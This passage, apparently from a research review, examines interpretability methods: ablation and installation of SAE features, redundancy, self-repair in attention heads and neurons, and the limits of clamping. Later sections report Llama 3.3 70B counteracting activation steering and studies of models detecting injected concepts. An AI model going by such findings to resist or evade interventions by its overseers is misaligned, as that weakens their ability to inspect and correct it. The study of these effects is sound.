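| Remove A and B together | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The scores are zero because B is still on in the first circuit and still off in the second. The model uses A in all three circuits, so a zero on one of these tests can't show that a feature is unused.

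This is why Che and Li measure use by taking the larger of removal and rescue. But rescue depends on the earlier edit. If that edit had turned off only A, the behaviour in the first circuit wouldn't have changed, and there would have been nothing to rescue.

Philosophers of causation have long discussed cases like the first circuit. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces the difficulty to defining a cause as something without which the effect would not have happened. When an effect has two causes and each is enough by itself, neither meets this definition. Mueller calls this overdetermination and argues that interpretability methods have the same problem when they change one component at a time. Such methods therefore consistently miss causes that have a backup.

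### Why these patterns are only suggestive

The evidence doesn't establish that Llama has several copies of the known–unknown signal or that Gemma needs several signals together, though both may be true.

The rescue result doesn't fit the simple picture of Llama. An earlier edit, at layer 12, stopped the model from abstaining on a net 50 questions. If this direction were enough to make the model abstain whatever else had changed, restoring it should have reversed nearly all of that effect, but it brought back only 13 abstentions. Perhaps the earlier edit also damaged something that the direction needs in order to work, in which case the circuit is more complicated than "either is enough".

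Removal may also be low because later layers change their output in response to the edit and make up for part of the loss. Che and Li note that this could have hidden some of the direction's effect in Llama. A backup that was already active can give the same score as a component that responds only after damage. Installation can instead overstate the direction's role, because a natural value in an unusual context may activate a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

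A better test of redundancy is to remove several components together. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, did this in GPT-2 Small, using sentences like the earlier one about Mary and John. They first classified the connections between the model's components. They labelled a connection AND if it mattered only when they disrupted it, OR if it mattered only when they restored it, and ADDER if it mattered in both tests, since the effects of ADDER connections should add up.

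They then removed one or two connections to the same component. Removing two AND connections did about as much damage as removing one, while removing two ADDER connections did much more damage than removing one. Removing a single OR connection had little effect. The OR connections mostly came from components that did the same job, while the AND connections came from components with different jobs, as one would expect if OR connections are backups for each other and AND connections are all required.

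Chen and colleagues also explain how connections can be mislabeled. Whether a connection counts as important depends on a cutoff. If more connections pass the disruption test than the restoration test, some that add only a little to the output will pass the first, fail the second, and be wrongly labeled AND. Chen and colleagues address this by making both tests select about the same number of connections. Che and Li report fractions without a cutoff, which avoids this mistake, but noisy estimates can still make a partial contribution look like a joint requirement.

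The effect of removing several features can be hard to interpret. In a related experiment, *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) removed fifteen features from GPT-2 that respond to particular people's names, and the model still chose the right name on 98% of prompts. The paper concludes that the network has redundant pathways. That may be true, but the features might also have contributed little to begin with. Accuracy is a coarse measure too, since a model can lose much of its preference for the right name and still choose it. Installing the same features in prompts with other names would help separate these explanations.

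Even a perfect score on all three tests doesn't prove that a model uses a direction. In the three-unit network that Makelov, Lange and Nanda described in 2023, copying the value along the misleading direction from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1 gives an output of 5, so the installation score is 1. Copying from input 1 into input 5 gives an output of 1, so the removal score is also 1. If an earlier edit makes the network behave as though the input were 1, restoring the direction's value returns the output to 5, so the rescue score is 1.

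Che and Li point out that this illusion arose inside MLPs, whereas their edits are to the residual stream, where it is less likely. The agreement features also weren't trained to make copying succeed, unlike the misleading direction in GPT-2. The risk for these 147 features is therefore probably small, but the tests alone don't remove it. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, similarly treats necessity and sufficiency as relative to the interventions and contexts that the researchers tried.

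### The case for amplifying a feature instead of removing it

Removal tests often miss features that have backups, so perhaps researchers should amplify features instead. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) argue this in *Many Are My Names*, a study of how Gemma 3 4B represents its default assistant character and the personas that users ask it to play. Amplifying one feature made the model stop playing a persona and describe what portraying it would feel like.

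They give two reasons why removing a single feature often fails. An SAE may split one representation over several features, so the others still carry the signal after one is removed. The model also has the same information at several tokens, and can recover at one token what the experimenter removed at another. In a preliminary check, removing a single feature rarely changed the behaviour they had linked to it.

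Amplifying a feature avoids both problems because it adds a signal without having to suppress every other source of it. It can also reveal effects that removal would miss. For instance, when Danilov and colleagues pushed some storytelling features below zero, the model wrote plainer stories and also began to comment on the story as an assistant.

This is a good reason not to trust a null result from removing one feature, but a weaker reason to trust a positive result from amplification. A feature the model doesn't use would also pass the preliminary check, since removing it would change nothing. Amplification can't distinguish an unused feature from a redundant one, because strongly amplifying an unused feature may still change what the model writes.

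Danilov and colleagues acknowledge that their steering takes the model outside its normal range. They added or subtracted twice each feature's peak activation at every token, and they interpret only the direction and consistency of the effects. Their filter required a consistent effect in at least two of six groups of outputs. When they tested 50 random directions at each of three layers, 72%, 60% and 40% passed, so passing the filter was poor evidence that a feature had any special role.

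The kind of effect was more informative. Of the 529 real features, 15 made the model act more like its default assistant, but none of the random directions did. If random directions had this effect as often as real features at the same layers, we would expect only three or four cases among the 86 random directions that passed, so finding none is fairly good but not overwhelming evidence that the effect is specific. Danilov and colleagues also warn against treating the features that switch the model into an immersed storytelling style as necessary or sufficient for that style.

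Installation keeps much of the advantage of amplification without the extreme values. In the circuit where either A or B is enough, it detects A even though B exists. Installing one feature at a time will still miss a signal that the SAE has split into many small pieces, because each piece contributes little. The experimenter can then install the pieces together, as Che and Li did with the agreement features.

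### Testing a whole dictionary of features

Another way to deal with split signals is to test all of an SAE's features at once. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) did this in GPT-2 Small with the same kind of Mary-and-John sentences, measuring how strongly the model preferred the correct name. Without any edit, this preference, $L$, averaged about 3.3.

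They worked with groups of attention heads that earlier research had found to share a role in the task. To test sufficiency, they replaced each head's output with the SAE's reconstruction and measured what fraction of the preference remained:

$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{L_{\text{reconstruction}}}{L_{\text{unedited}}}$$

To test necessity, they did the opposite, keeping only the average output and the part that the SAE had failed to reconstruct. They compared the result with an edit that kept the average alone:

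$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{|L_{\text{average+error}} - L_{\text{average}}|}{|L_{\text{unedited}} - L_{\text{average}}|}$$

Suppose that keeping only the average lowers the preference from 3.3 to 0.3, and that adding back the error raises it to 0.9. The error restores 0.6 of the 3.0 that the first edit removed, so the necessity score is $1 - 0.6/3.0 = 0.8$. A score of 1 would mean that everything useful was in the features.

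SAEs trained on sentences of this type did well on both tests, while SAEs trained on general text did not. Makelov and colleagues suggest that general text is a poorer match for the task. For comparison, they built a dictionary by hand from the average activations for each name and each word order, which shows that a few features can in principle capture what the model needs for this task.

Unlike installation and removal, these scores measure whether a dictionary as a whole preserves the information that the model needs, so a dictionary could pass even if every label in it were wrong. To test the features themselves, Makelov and colleagues removed one feature, added another, and checked whether the model then answered as it would with the intended name or word order. The best SAEs trained on the task sentences came close to the hand-built dictionary, and basic SAEs trained on general text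 did worse than basic ones trained on the task sentences.

Researchers usually study features from SAEs trained on general text, such as the Gemma entity features. When one of these features fails a test, the model may not use the concept the feature is labeled with, or the SAE may have captured that concept badly. The broader Gemma direction scored higher, which suggests that the second explanation is partly right.

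## Truth-judgement neurons and the later neurons that offset their loss

When researchers remove one part of a language model, later parts may make up for some of the loss, an effect called self-repair in interpretability research. Che and Li suggested that this could have happened in Llama. Self-repair happens within a single pass through the network, unlike a brain's adjustment after an injury or a model's correction of itself over several sentences.

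### The Hydra effect

Self-repair became widely known through McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport a player plays. They then replaced the output of one attention layer, which moves information between tokens, with its output on a different prompt. In one example, replacing the output of attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the model's top answer. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the top answer's score, also lowered it less after the replacement.

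McGrath and colleagues detected these changes by comparing two measures of a component's importance. The *total effect* of an edit is the change in the output when the rest of the network is free to respond. The *direct effect* is the change when the experimenter holds every other component at its unedited value. If $Y$ is the logit of the top answer, $z'$ is the new value of the edited component $z$, and $m$ is the unedited value of all the other components $M$, then

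$$\text{total effect} = Y(z \leftarrow z') - Y$$
$$\text{direct effect} = Y(z \leftarrow z',\; M \leftarrow m) - Y$$

In most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although we might expect it to be larger because removing a component should also harm later components that rely on it. Compensation was strongest in the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost logit. McGrath and colleagues therefore warn against treating a component as unimportant just because removing it has little effect. They also ruled out the popular explanation that models learn to compensate from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of the network, because their model was trained without it.

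Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same thing on ordinary text in several families of models. They removed one attention head at a time, a head being one of the parallel units in an attention layer, and defined self-repair as the difference between the two effects:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

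For example, suppose a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct next word, but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2. The self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. An experimenter who measured only the total effect would underestimate the head's direct contribution by more than half.

Self-repair occurred in many later layers, but it was incomplete and irregular. Later layers could compensate almost fully for the loss of a head on one token and barely at all for the same head on another. Sometimes they overcompensated, so removing a helpful head made the correct word more likely. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was "unlikely to have a single clear mechanistic explanation".

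### Compensation without a backup

Rushing and Nanda identified two mechanisms that offset the loss of a head, and neither involves a spare component taking over. One is the rescaling of the residual vector to a standard size. Suppose the correct word's logit is 15, and removing a head with a direct effect of 0.5 also shortens the vector by about 2%. The logit should fall to 14.5, but rescaling multiplies what remains by about 1.02, which brings it back to 14.8. The head now seems to contribute only 0.2, although no later component has changed its behavior. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that, on the tokens where a head's direct effect was largest, rescaling offset about 30% of that effect on average.

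In the other mechanism, which they call anti-erasure, an early component adds $x$ to a logit, and a later component that reads the early one's output subtracts $0.7x$. Removing the early component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$.

This is like a worker who pays 70% tax and loses £100 of pay. Their take-home pay falls by only £30 because they owe £70 less tax, although the tax rate hasn't changed and nobody has compensated them. An insurance policy that paid £70 for every £100 of lost pay would also leave them £30 worse off. We can't tell the two apart from the fall in take-home pay alone.

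### The neurons behind a true-or-false verdict

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair usually works like the tax. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families) whether short statements were true or false. Each true statement was paired with a false one that differed only in the fact it asserted. The score was the average logit of the words for the right verdict minus the average logit of the words for the wrong one. They kept only pairs on which the unedited model got both verdicts right, between 478 and 598 for each model.

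Ahmad and colleagues found that much of the verdict depended on one core neuron in Llama and two in each of the other models, where a neuron is a single unit inside an MLP. When they replaced the core neurons' values with those from the opposite statement, the score fell by 52.7% to 56.6%. These are total effects, so they include any compensation that took place.

To study that compensation, the researchers needed to remove the core's signal gradually. They defined a dose, $\lambda$, that sets a core neuron's activation relative to its natural values on the two statements. If the neuron's activation is $a$ on the statement in front of the model and $a'$ on its partner, the edited activation is

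$$a(\lambda) = \frac{a + a'}{2} + \lambda\,\frac{a - a'}{2}$$

At a dose of +1 the neuron has its unedited value, and at −1 it has the value from the opposite statement. At 0 it is halfway between the two, so it carries no information about which statement the model has read.

Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. For the true statement, the doses +1, 0 and −1 correspond to activations of 6, 4 and 2. Zero ablation, which sets the activation to 0, is a dose of −2, well beyond the false statement's value. For the false statement, the same ablation is a dose of +2, which makes the neuron's signal of falsehood stronger than usual. Zero ablation therefore, in effect, signals that both statements are false instead of removing the neuron's information.

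Other standard ablations have similar problems. Replacing the activation with its average gives a dose near 0 for most pairs, but Ahmad and colleagues found doses with magnitudes as large as 5.1, because the dose's denominator is small when a pair's activations are similar. Copying the activation from a randomly chosen statement gives a dose near +1 or −1, depending on whether that statement is true.

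Ahmad and colleagues suggest that these uncontrolled doses explain the noise in earlier studies. This seems plausible for tasks with two opposite answers. It's less clear for Rushing and Nanda's experiments, which used ordinary text with no opposite class to define the scale. Ahmad and colleagues didn't repeat those experiments.

### A neuron that seems to step in

The researchers then measured how much each later neuron contributed to the verdict at each dose. With the core fixed, they replaced the later neuron's activation with its activation on the partner statement, computed with the core at the same dose. A fall in the score means the neuron had been supporting the verdict, and a rise means it had been opposing it. Within the natural range, from −1 to +1, the contribution $E$ was close to a straight line:

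$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \text{gain} \times \lambda$$

"Own" is the later neuron's contribution when the core carries no signal, based on information from elsewhere. "Gain" is how strongly its contribution follows the core. Ahmad and colleagues call a neuron with a negative gain a counterweight and one with a positive gain a relay.

In an invented example, a later neuron has own = 1 and gain = −3. In the unedited model it contributes $1 - 3 = -2$, so it opposes the verdict. At a dose of 0 it contributes +1, and at −1 it contributes $1 + 3 = +4$. Someone who saw only the unedited and ablated models would think the neuron had switched from opposing the verdict to supporting it when the core failed. But own and gain are the same at every dose, so the way the neuron responds to the core hasn't changed.

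A clamp that fixes the core at the same value for both statements can't produce the +4. The doses for the two statements are then equal and opposite, like the −2 and +2 in the zero-ablation example, so the later neuron's average contribution is its own part, +1. Such a clamp can stop a counterweight from opposing the core's signal, but it can't reverse the signal.

In Gemma, one later neuron that promotes the word "wrong" does offset the loss of truth-judgement neurons. Summed over true and false statements, its contribution rose from −2.1 in the unedited model to +1.1 at a dose of −1. Ahmad and colleagues highlight a larger rise, to +3.9, but at a dose of −7, which is far outside the natural range.

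A counterweight can support the verdict even in the unedited model if its own part is large enough. It then supports the verdict more when the core's signal weakens. One attention direction in Mistral did this, with a fitted contribution of about 0.22 at +1 and 0.38 at −1.

### How good is the straight line?

Ahmad and colleagues chose which components to test from the weights alone, picking neurons and other directions that promote or suppress words like "true", "false" and "fake" when they write to the residual stream. Of the 81 components that came after a core neuron, 68 had a gain reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Of the remaining 13, seven hardly responded and six narrowly missed the cutoff.

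They fitted each line at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then ran the model at +½ and −½. The lines explained between 65% and 91% of the variation at these new doses, depending on the model, and the typical error was 9% of the component's full range. This accuracy required separate "own" values for true and false statements. With one shared value, the predictions for Mistral were worse than guessing each component's average.

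However, the new doses lay between the old ones, where almost any smooth curve would fit well. A quadratic curve had about a sixth of the line's squared error, measured relative to the noise. The straight line is therefore a useful approximation, but calling it a law somewhat overstates the fit. For the argument about self-repair, the exact shape matters less than the fact that the later components already responded at half doses, with no sign that the core had to fail first.

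The weights give some further support. Each core neuron writes along a fixed direction, and each later neuron has fixed weights that determine which directions it responds to. The gain tended to be larger when the two were better aligned, with rank correlations from 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models. Computing this alignment requires only the weights, so it suggests that the connection existed before any ablation. The alignment doesn't predict whether a component is a counterweight or a relay. It also tracks how much a component contributes in the unedited model about as well as it tracks the gain, so it isn't specific evidence for the gain.

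Ahmad and colleagues also tried the method on GPT-2 Small, using the sentences about Mary and John. Heads called *name movers* copy the correct name to the output, and *backups* seem to take over when an experimenter removes the name movers. A *copy-suppression* head lowers the score of whatever name the model is about to give. When the researchers varied the dose of two name movers, seven of the ten later heads they could affect responded linearly, all with negative gains. The copy-suppression head had by far the largest gain. Earlier researchers had labelled seven of the ten heads as backups, and five of these backups responded linearly with negative gains, but the gains were small.

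### Why rescaling seems to matter less

Ahmad and colleagues calculate that rescaling explains at most 4.5% of the response in the three neurons they checked, one each from Llama, Gemma and Qwen. This need not conflict with the 30% that Rushing and Nanda reported, because Ahmad and colleagues were trying to explain how a neuron that opposes the verdict comes to support it. Rescaling can't cause that change, since it multiplies every contribution by the same positive number.

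The edits also differed. Deleting a head usually shortens the residual vector, and rescaling then strengthens what is left. Swapping in the value from the opposite statement may barely change the vector's length or even increase it. Ahmad and colleagues say that their result doesn't carry over to deletion. The percentages also have different denominators, since the 30% is a share of the removed head's direct effect and the 4.5% is a share of the later neuron's response.

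In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) deleted ten heads that retrieve the correct name in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2, and split the compensation into parts that add up to the total. The rest of the network restored 0.97 logits, of which rescaling supplied about 0.14, or roughly 14%. So rescaling matters more under deletion, but most of the compensation in this experiment came from other components.

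### Fixed gains or backups that switch on

Some researchers still think that models contain real backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes backups in GPT-2 Small as dormant components that become active when the name movers are removed. The correct name's logit is normally 2.57 higher than the incorrect name's, and removing three name movers changed this difference by only 0.28. Removing those three heads and eight known backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the total from removing each head alone.

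Gong and colleagues look for backups by removing each head from the intact model and again from a model without the name movers. A head that matters much more the second time is probably a backup. This method ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When they first removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, it did slightly worse than chance. The backups therefore respond to the loss of these particular name movers, not to damage in general.

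They also prove that a dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component if we measure each component only in the intact model. However, a component that looks dormant might still have a fixed gain. For example, if own = 3 and gain = −3, the two cancel in the intact model, but at a dose of 0 the component contributes 3. The table compares this component with an invented backup that actually switches on when the dose falls to 0.

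| Dose of the core | Fixed gain (own 3, gain −3) | Backup that switches on at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| +1 (unedited) | 0 | 0 |
| +½ | 1.5 | 0 |
| 0 (no signal) | 3 | 3 |
| −½ | 4.5 | 3 |
| −1 (opposite class) | 6 | 3 |

An experiment that compares only +1 with 0 can't distinguish heads with fixed gains from heads that behave like switches, even with precise measurements. Half doses can help distinguish them. In GPT-2 Small, the heads that followed the straight line at the main doses also stayed close to it at the half doses, which is fairly good evidence that at least five of the supposed backups have fixed gains. Some heads may still behave like switches, because the other two that Ahmad and colleagues could reach showed no reliable response, and Gong and colleagues removed three name movers where Ahmad and colleagues edited two. Ahmad and colleagues accept that a component could have almost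 no gain in the unedited model and become active only under ablation.

The results from GPT-2 XL are also inconclusive. Of the 0.97 logits restored, 0.32 came from copy-suppression heads that were already lowering the correct name's score and now lowered it less. Another 0.51, which Gupta and colleagues call the backup response, came from all other heads and MLPs together, but many of these could be counterweights too.

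### What it means when suppressing a feature does nothing

If suppressing a feature leaves the behaviour unchanged, the implications for the unedited model depend on how the loss is offset. If something always cancels the feature's effect, as a 100% tax cancels any extra pay, then changing the feature makes no difference to the output even in normal use. The ablation correctly measures the feature's net effect but misses two large contributions that cancel out. If a backup switches on only when the feature is missing, as full insurance replaces a worker's pay only when it stops, the unedited model may depend on the feature entirely, and the ablation would still show no effect.

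Gupta and colleagues show how to test whether compensation is hiding an effect. In Pythia models of different sizes, they removed a similar amount of direct contribution from heads that retrieve the correct name. They then repeated the removal while holding the main compensating heads, including the copy-suppression heads, at their unedited outputs. The numbers are in logits, and a negative loss means the model's preference for the correct name became stronger.

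| Model | Direct contribution removed | Loss in the output | Loss with compensating heads held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.73 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | 0.82 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.77 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.02 |

In the smallest model, a researcher who looked only at the output would have concluded that the removed heads did nothing useful, but holding the later heads fixed revealed almost the whole loss. In the 2.8B model, the loss with later heads fixed was twice the removed heads' direct contribution, perhaps because the fixed heads also affect other components. This test is therefore better at detecting compensation than at measuring its size.

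Compensation also became weaker in the larger models. The copy-suppression heads normally lower the correct name's score by about 1.1 logits in the 410M model and 0.2 in the 12B model, so the larger model has less suppression to remove. This is only one task, but Gupta and colleagues found a similar overall trend in a second family of models, OPT. A null result in a small model may therefore not hold in a larger one.

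Holding later components fixed blocks both a counterweight and a switch, so it still wouldn't distinguish them. Clamping the feature at intermediate values can, provided the feature has two natural values to move between. The experimenter may also need to suppress several features together. In the three models with two core neurons, editing both moved the later components more than editing either one, because editing only one left the other carrying the signal.

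Strong clamps are harder to interpret. Suppose a feature's activation is 10 on text about a bridge and 0 on other text. Setting it to 0 on the bridge text is a dose of −1, the edge of the range where the straight line holds. Clamping it to −5 times its maximum, as Templeton and colleagues did with the code-error feature, would be a dose of −11, and raising it to ten times its maximum on other text would be a dose of −19. Ahmad and colleagues tested doses only down to −7, and only 10 of the 68 components stayed on their lines past −1. For the Gemma neuron that promotes "wrong", the line predicts a contribution of about 9.7 at a dose of −7, but the measured value was 3.9.

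For true statements, each further step up in clamp strength shifted the verdict by about the same amount in Llama, while in Gemma the shift per step shrank from 2.85 logits to 0.54. We therefore can't use a strong clamp's effect to calculate how much a later component offsets a feature in ordinary use.

Ahmad and colleagues chose components with recognisable labels, so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays may not hold for the rest of the network. Their main experiments used one task and measured a single word of output. None of these studies of self-repair suppressed an SAE feature, and McGrath and colleagues left open whether the Hydra effect occurs for features. If suppressing an SAE feature has no effect, other components may be compensating, the feature may be redundant, or, more simply, the model may not use it.

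## How Llama 3.3 70B returns to the question while it is being steered

Besides self-repair, a model can also offset a clamp over the course of a long answer, because each token it produces becomes part of the input for the next. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, found that Llama 3.3 70B sometimes goes off topic under steering, writes that it has made a mistake, and returns to the question while the steering is still on. They call this endogenous steering resistance.

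### Pushing an answer off topic

The researchers gave five models 38 requests, such as explaining how to organise a closet or calculate a probability. As each model answered, they added a multiple of one SAE feature's decoder direction at every token. They chose features at random, after excluding the 100 most active in the model's normal answer to that request. They also excluded features with abstract labels, because it is easier to recognise that an answer has drifted towards Hawaiian tourism than that it has become more diplomatic.

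A judge model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, scored each attempt from 0 to 100 for how well it answered the question and avoided the feature's topic. Weak steering had hardly any effect and strong steering produced nonsense, so for each feature the researchers searched for the strength at which first attempts averaged 30. Unsteered answers averaged about 90. Most steered attempts either stayed largely on the question or derailed completely, so the average of 30 reflects a mix of the two.

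In one example, McKenzie and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B about probability while steering it with a feature for body positions. The model began to list standing, sitting and lying positions, and this first attempt scored 0. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability in a second attempt, which scored 75. The second attempt included a stray reference to Snell's law, from optics, which the researchers take as a sign that the steering was still having an effect.

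Llama 3.3 70B restarted 7.4% of its 4,877 steered answers. About half of the restarts scored higher than the first attempt, so 3.8% of steered answers improved after a restart. That rate was below 1% in Llama 3.1 8B and three Gemma 2 models. None of the 7,892 answers written without steering contained a restart, so the steering causes the restarts, directly or indirectly.

The judge counted a new attempt only if the model explicitly started again. The smaller models may recover more often than the judge counted, by drifting back to the question without announcing it. The study also included only one large model, so we can't tell whether its size or its training makes the difference.

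The 70B model's SAE came from layer 50, but the researchers steered at layer 33, where the same direction may have a different meaning. This probably doesn't matter for the main result, because 3.6% of answers restarted and improved when they steered with vectors recorded at layer 33 from random Wikipedia articles.

Recovery was most common at strengths slightly below the calibrated one. This makes sense, since weak steering leaves nothing to correct and strong steering prevents coherent writing. But the peak rate in this experiment was only 1.0%, or two or three of about 226 answers, so the exact position of the peak is uncertain.

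### A reaction to the steering or to the text?

The model might restart because its activations are unusual, or because the answer so far is about the wrong thing. To find out, McKenzie and colleagues gave the unsteered model the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered answers as the opening of its own answer. The model restarted 7.0% to 13.5% of the time, depending on the length of the opening, and about 95% of these restarts improved the answer. In comparable steered runs, it restarted 2% to 3% of the time, and about half of the restarts improved the answer.

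Off-topic text is therefore enough to trigger a restart, and steering seems to make restarts rarer and less successful. The disturbed activations could also contribute to restarts, but they aren't needed to explain why restarts happen.

The model's behavior afterwards is harder to explain, because once it has written a few sentences about probability, it might stay on topic just by continuing them. The researchers tested this on 447 recovery episodes, using a simpler judge whose scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones.

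| Text scored, all written under steering | Average score |
|---|---|
| An answer with no opening supplied | 8.7 |
| The continuation of an on-topic opening as long as the model's recovery | 30.4 |
| The model's own text after it restarted | 54.5 |

The supplied opening raised the score by about 22 points, a little under half of the 46-point gain in the real recoveries. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the model's own correction may provide more helpful context than a generic opening, or that some internal mechanism may counteract the steering.

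Selection could also explain part of the difference. The paper defines successful resistance as a restart that improves on the first attempt, so the real recoveries were presumably in the sample because they had gone well. The continuations of supplied openings didn't have to meet this condition. It would be fairer to rerun the steered model several times from the point of each restart and score every result. Until somebody does this, the extra 24 points are weak evidence that the model actively resists the steering.

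### Setting 26 features to zero

McKenzie and colleagues then looked for features that contribute to the restarts. They compared answers paired with the right question to answers paired with a wrong one, and found 26 features whose activity differed. They set all 26 to zero during steering. As a control, they did the same with random features that were active about as often and as strongly. They also repeated the main test on 20 new questions.

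| Condition | Answers | Restarted | Restarted and improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original questions, no features zeroed | 4,877 | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| Original questions, 26 features zeroed | 4,875 | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| Original questions, random features zeroed | 14,450 | 7.9% | 4.2% |
| New questions, no features zeroed | 239 | 9.6% | 5.0% |
| New questions, 26 features zeroed | 238 | 5.9% | 3.8% |

On the original questions, restarts fell by about 25%, which is too large to be due to chance in a sample of this size. The random features produced no such drop. This is good evidence that the steered model uses the 26 features when it restarts. The new questions add little evidence, because successful recoveries fell only from 12 answers to 9. McKenzie and colleagues report reductions of 30–45% on these questions, but the reduction for the full set of 26 features is 24%.

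The experiment only tests removing the features from a steered model. It doesn't show whether they are sufficient to cause a restart. Testing that would require copying their values from an off-topic answer into an on-topic one. It also can't show that the model uses them without steering. That would be easy to test with the supplied openings, since the unsteered model restarts there too. The three-quarters of restarts that remained might depend on other features, or later components might have compensated for the loss.

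The result gives even less support to any label for the features. McKenzie and colleagues at first called them "off-topic detectors", but dropped the name because about half were no more active, or were less active, on off-topic text. Some have automatically generated labels such as "hesitation" or "sarcastic backtracking". Zeroing these might only make the model less likely to write "wait", without affecting any process that checks whether the answer is relevant. McKenzie and colleagues therefore claim only that the set contributes to explicit restarts.

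### Can a model report what was injected?

Other experiments test directly whether a model can detect a change to its activations. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, which Anthropic first published in October 2025, Lindsey (2026) told Claude models that a researcher might inject a "thought" and asked whether they detected one. To make a vector for a word such as "bread", he recorded the activations for "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words.

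At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. It usually didn't report weak injections, and under strong ones it tended to talk about the concept instead of answering the question.

An answer counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, since otherwise it could have inferred the injection from its own words. In one trial that failed this test, Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything, then wrote "amphitheaters wait, that's odd" and changed its answer. This looks much like the restarts in Llama 3.3 70B.

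Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, ruled out that route more completely. They steered Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while it processed an earlier exchange with fixed wording, then switched the steering off and asked the model about it. The visible text was the same with and without steering, so any difference in the answer had to come from the cache, the intermediate results that a model saves for earlier tokens. By default, steering barely changed the probability of "yes". When the prompt explained how a model might detect steering, steering raised that probability from 0.8% to 39.9%.

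Their smaller replication included Llama 3.3 70B. Without an explanation, it was 75.2% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing, but the explanation that had helped Qwen lowered its accuracy to 37.9%. Llama can therefore carry some usable trace of an injection, though this doesn't show that it uses the trace when it recovers from steering.

A model can report that a concept was injected without being able to identify it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's experiment on two large open models. When Qwen3-235B named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 75% of the time. Stopping the injection before the answer began hardly affected how often the model reported an injection, but it made the model mention the right concept much less often. Correct naming therefore seems to depend largely on ordinary steering, which makes the concept's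 name more likely to come up.

Some of the "yes" answers are also suspect. At one setting, the injected model said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. At many layers, it was as likely to say that another model had been injected as that it had been injected itself. Lederman and Mahowald still found more "yes" answers to the real question than to their controls at some layers, so a general tendency to agree doesn't explain all of the "yes" answers.

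*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang et al., 2026) traces a possible mechanism in Gemma 3 27B. By default, a group of late "gate" features pushes the model to answer "no". An injection activates many earlier features, which suppress the gates. Returning the gates to their uninjected values cut reports of an injection from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying their values from an injected run into an uninjected one produced reports up to 25.1% of the time. This is stronger evidence of a causal role than zeroing 26 features in Llama, because the experiments both removed and installed the injection's effect on the gates, and the resulting changes were larger.

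A report can also name the right concept but misidentify its source. Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Did I See It or Think It?*, injected concepts into models that also process images. Gemma 3 27B named the concept as an injected thought in 35% of trials with a blank grey image. When the injection was twice as strong, it said in 51% of trials that it could *see* the object.

### The next token and the whole answer

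These findings complicate how clamping experiments are usually interpreted. If a clamped model behaves strangely, part of the behaviour may be a response to the disturbance, or to the odd text the disturbance produced, and have little to do with what the feature represents.

Random directions are only a partial control for this. In Gemma 3 27B, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues found that concept vectors led the model to report an injection in 45% of trials, while random vectors of the same relative size never did. A model may therefore react differently to a meaningful but misplaced concept than to noise. Steering with unrelated features of the same size would be a better check.

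The reaction through text also means that a feature's effect depends on how much of the answer we measure. For a fixed question $x$ and answer so far $y$, the effect of a clamp on the next token $w$ is

$$P_{\text{clamped}}(w \mid x, y) - P_{\text{unedited}}(w \mid x, y)$$

Both terms use the same $y$. When we compare whole answers, though, the clamped model has written its own $y$, so each new token depends on that text as well as on the clamp. The text may reinforce the clamp's effect or, as in the probability example, reverse much of it.

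Berg and Kaiser (2026) separated these influences in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*. They had models write about two meaningless places, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2", and steered the models towards positive or negative feelings while they wrote about one of the two. They then switched the steering off and asked the models which zone they would choose.

In OLMo-2-32B, more positive steering made the model favour the steered zone even when it reprocessed the finished text without steering, so the text alone carried part of the effect. Keeping the cache from the steered run added to the effect. The cache also shifted the choice when the researchers steered the model only while it reprocessed text it had written without steering. They found robust effects of this kind in five of seven models. A clamp can therefore keep affecting behaviour after the experimenter removes it, through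 both the text and the cache.

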